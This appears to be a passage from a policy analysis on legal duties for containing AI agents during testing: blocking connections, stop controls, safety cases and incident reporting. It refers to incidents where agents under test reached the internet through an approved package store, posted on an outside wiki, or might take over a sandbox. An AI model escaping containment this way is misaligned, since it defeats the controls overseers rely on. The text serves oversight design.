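To close these gaps, a legislature could prescribe technical controls. Most of these already appear in Anthropic's August practices and the October US guidance, which together call for blocking every unapproved connection, attacking the boundary to test it before use, and making sure someone can stop the run. An inspector could check such rules fairly easily, and they would have prevented the errors at Irregular. They would have helped less at OpenAI, where the connection to the package store was approved.

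The usual objection to binding requirements is that prescribed controls quickly become outdated. Singer and colleagues warn that governments that respond too early may entrench ineffective policies, but also that delay leaves society exposed. The objection is much stronger against a rule that specifies a particular kind of sandbox than against a rule that an agent must not reach any unapproved address, because the latter sets the result and leaves the method open. An agency could revise the details regularly, as the Kill Switch Act would require every year for its own rules.

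The law could instead require testers to show that their containment is adequate for the model they are testing, even if the agent takes over the sandbox or a connected service. The standard of proof would then rise as models improved. But the reviewers would have to be competent, because inexperienced ones could accept a written case in which the testers had underestimated the agent. The EU's enforcement unit and its American counterpart are both small.

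A regulator also could not approve each test in the few days that Irregular usually takes. It could instead approve an environment once and review it again after a repair, a change of harness or the arrival of a stronger model.

Requiring only incident reports would cost the least and leave technical choices to the testers. Its main weakness is that a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, and outside researchers, not OpenAI, found the posts on the German wiki. A reporting duty alone therefore favours companies that monitor their tests less. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly criticises the Californian law, arguing that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

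OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would correct some of this. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations open a channel for reports from affected outsiders, which would also correct some of it. Making that channel compulsory would place little burden on organisations.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer write a case that its system does not threaten national security, and that any event that weakens a claim in the case count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to notify the government, which could then coordinate an emergency response and investigate the cause. This avoids the main problem with SB 53, because a report would not depend on deaths or on a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had claimed in its case that agents could not reach the internet through the package store,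 it would have had to report in the spring, when staff noticed that they could.

The proposal requires the case before public release, but a law on test environments would have to require it earlier, before training or testing begins. The law would also need to guard against vague claims, since a company that promises little has little to report. It could do this with fixed controls, by requiring every case to include a few set claims, for example that agents have no unapproved connections, that a person can stop every run, and that the environment has withstood an attack by an agent at least as capable as the one under test.

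Strict containment duties would delay some tests. The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk evaluations for about two months while it improved its security, so it could not use them to learn what new models could do during that time. Limiting the full duties to tests of agents that have internet access or reduced safeguards would avoid delaying most other tests. Developers might respond by testing less, but the EU's code already obliges its signatories to test their most capable models before release. A containment rule is safest when paired with a duty to test, so that a company can't avoid the cost of a secure environment by not testing.
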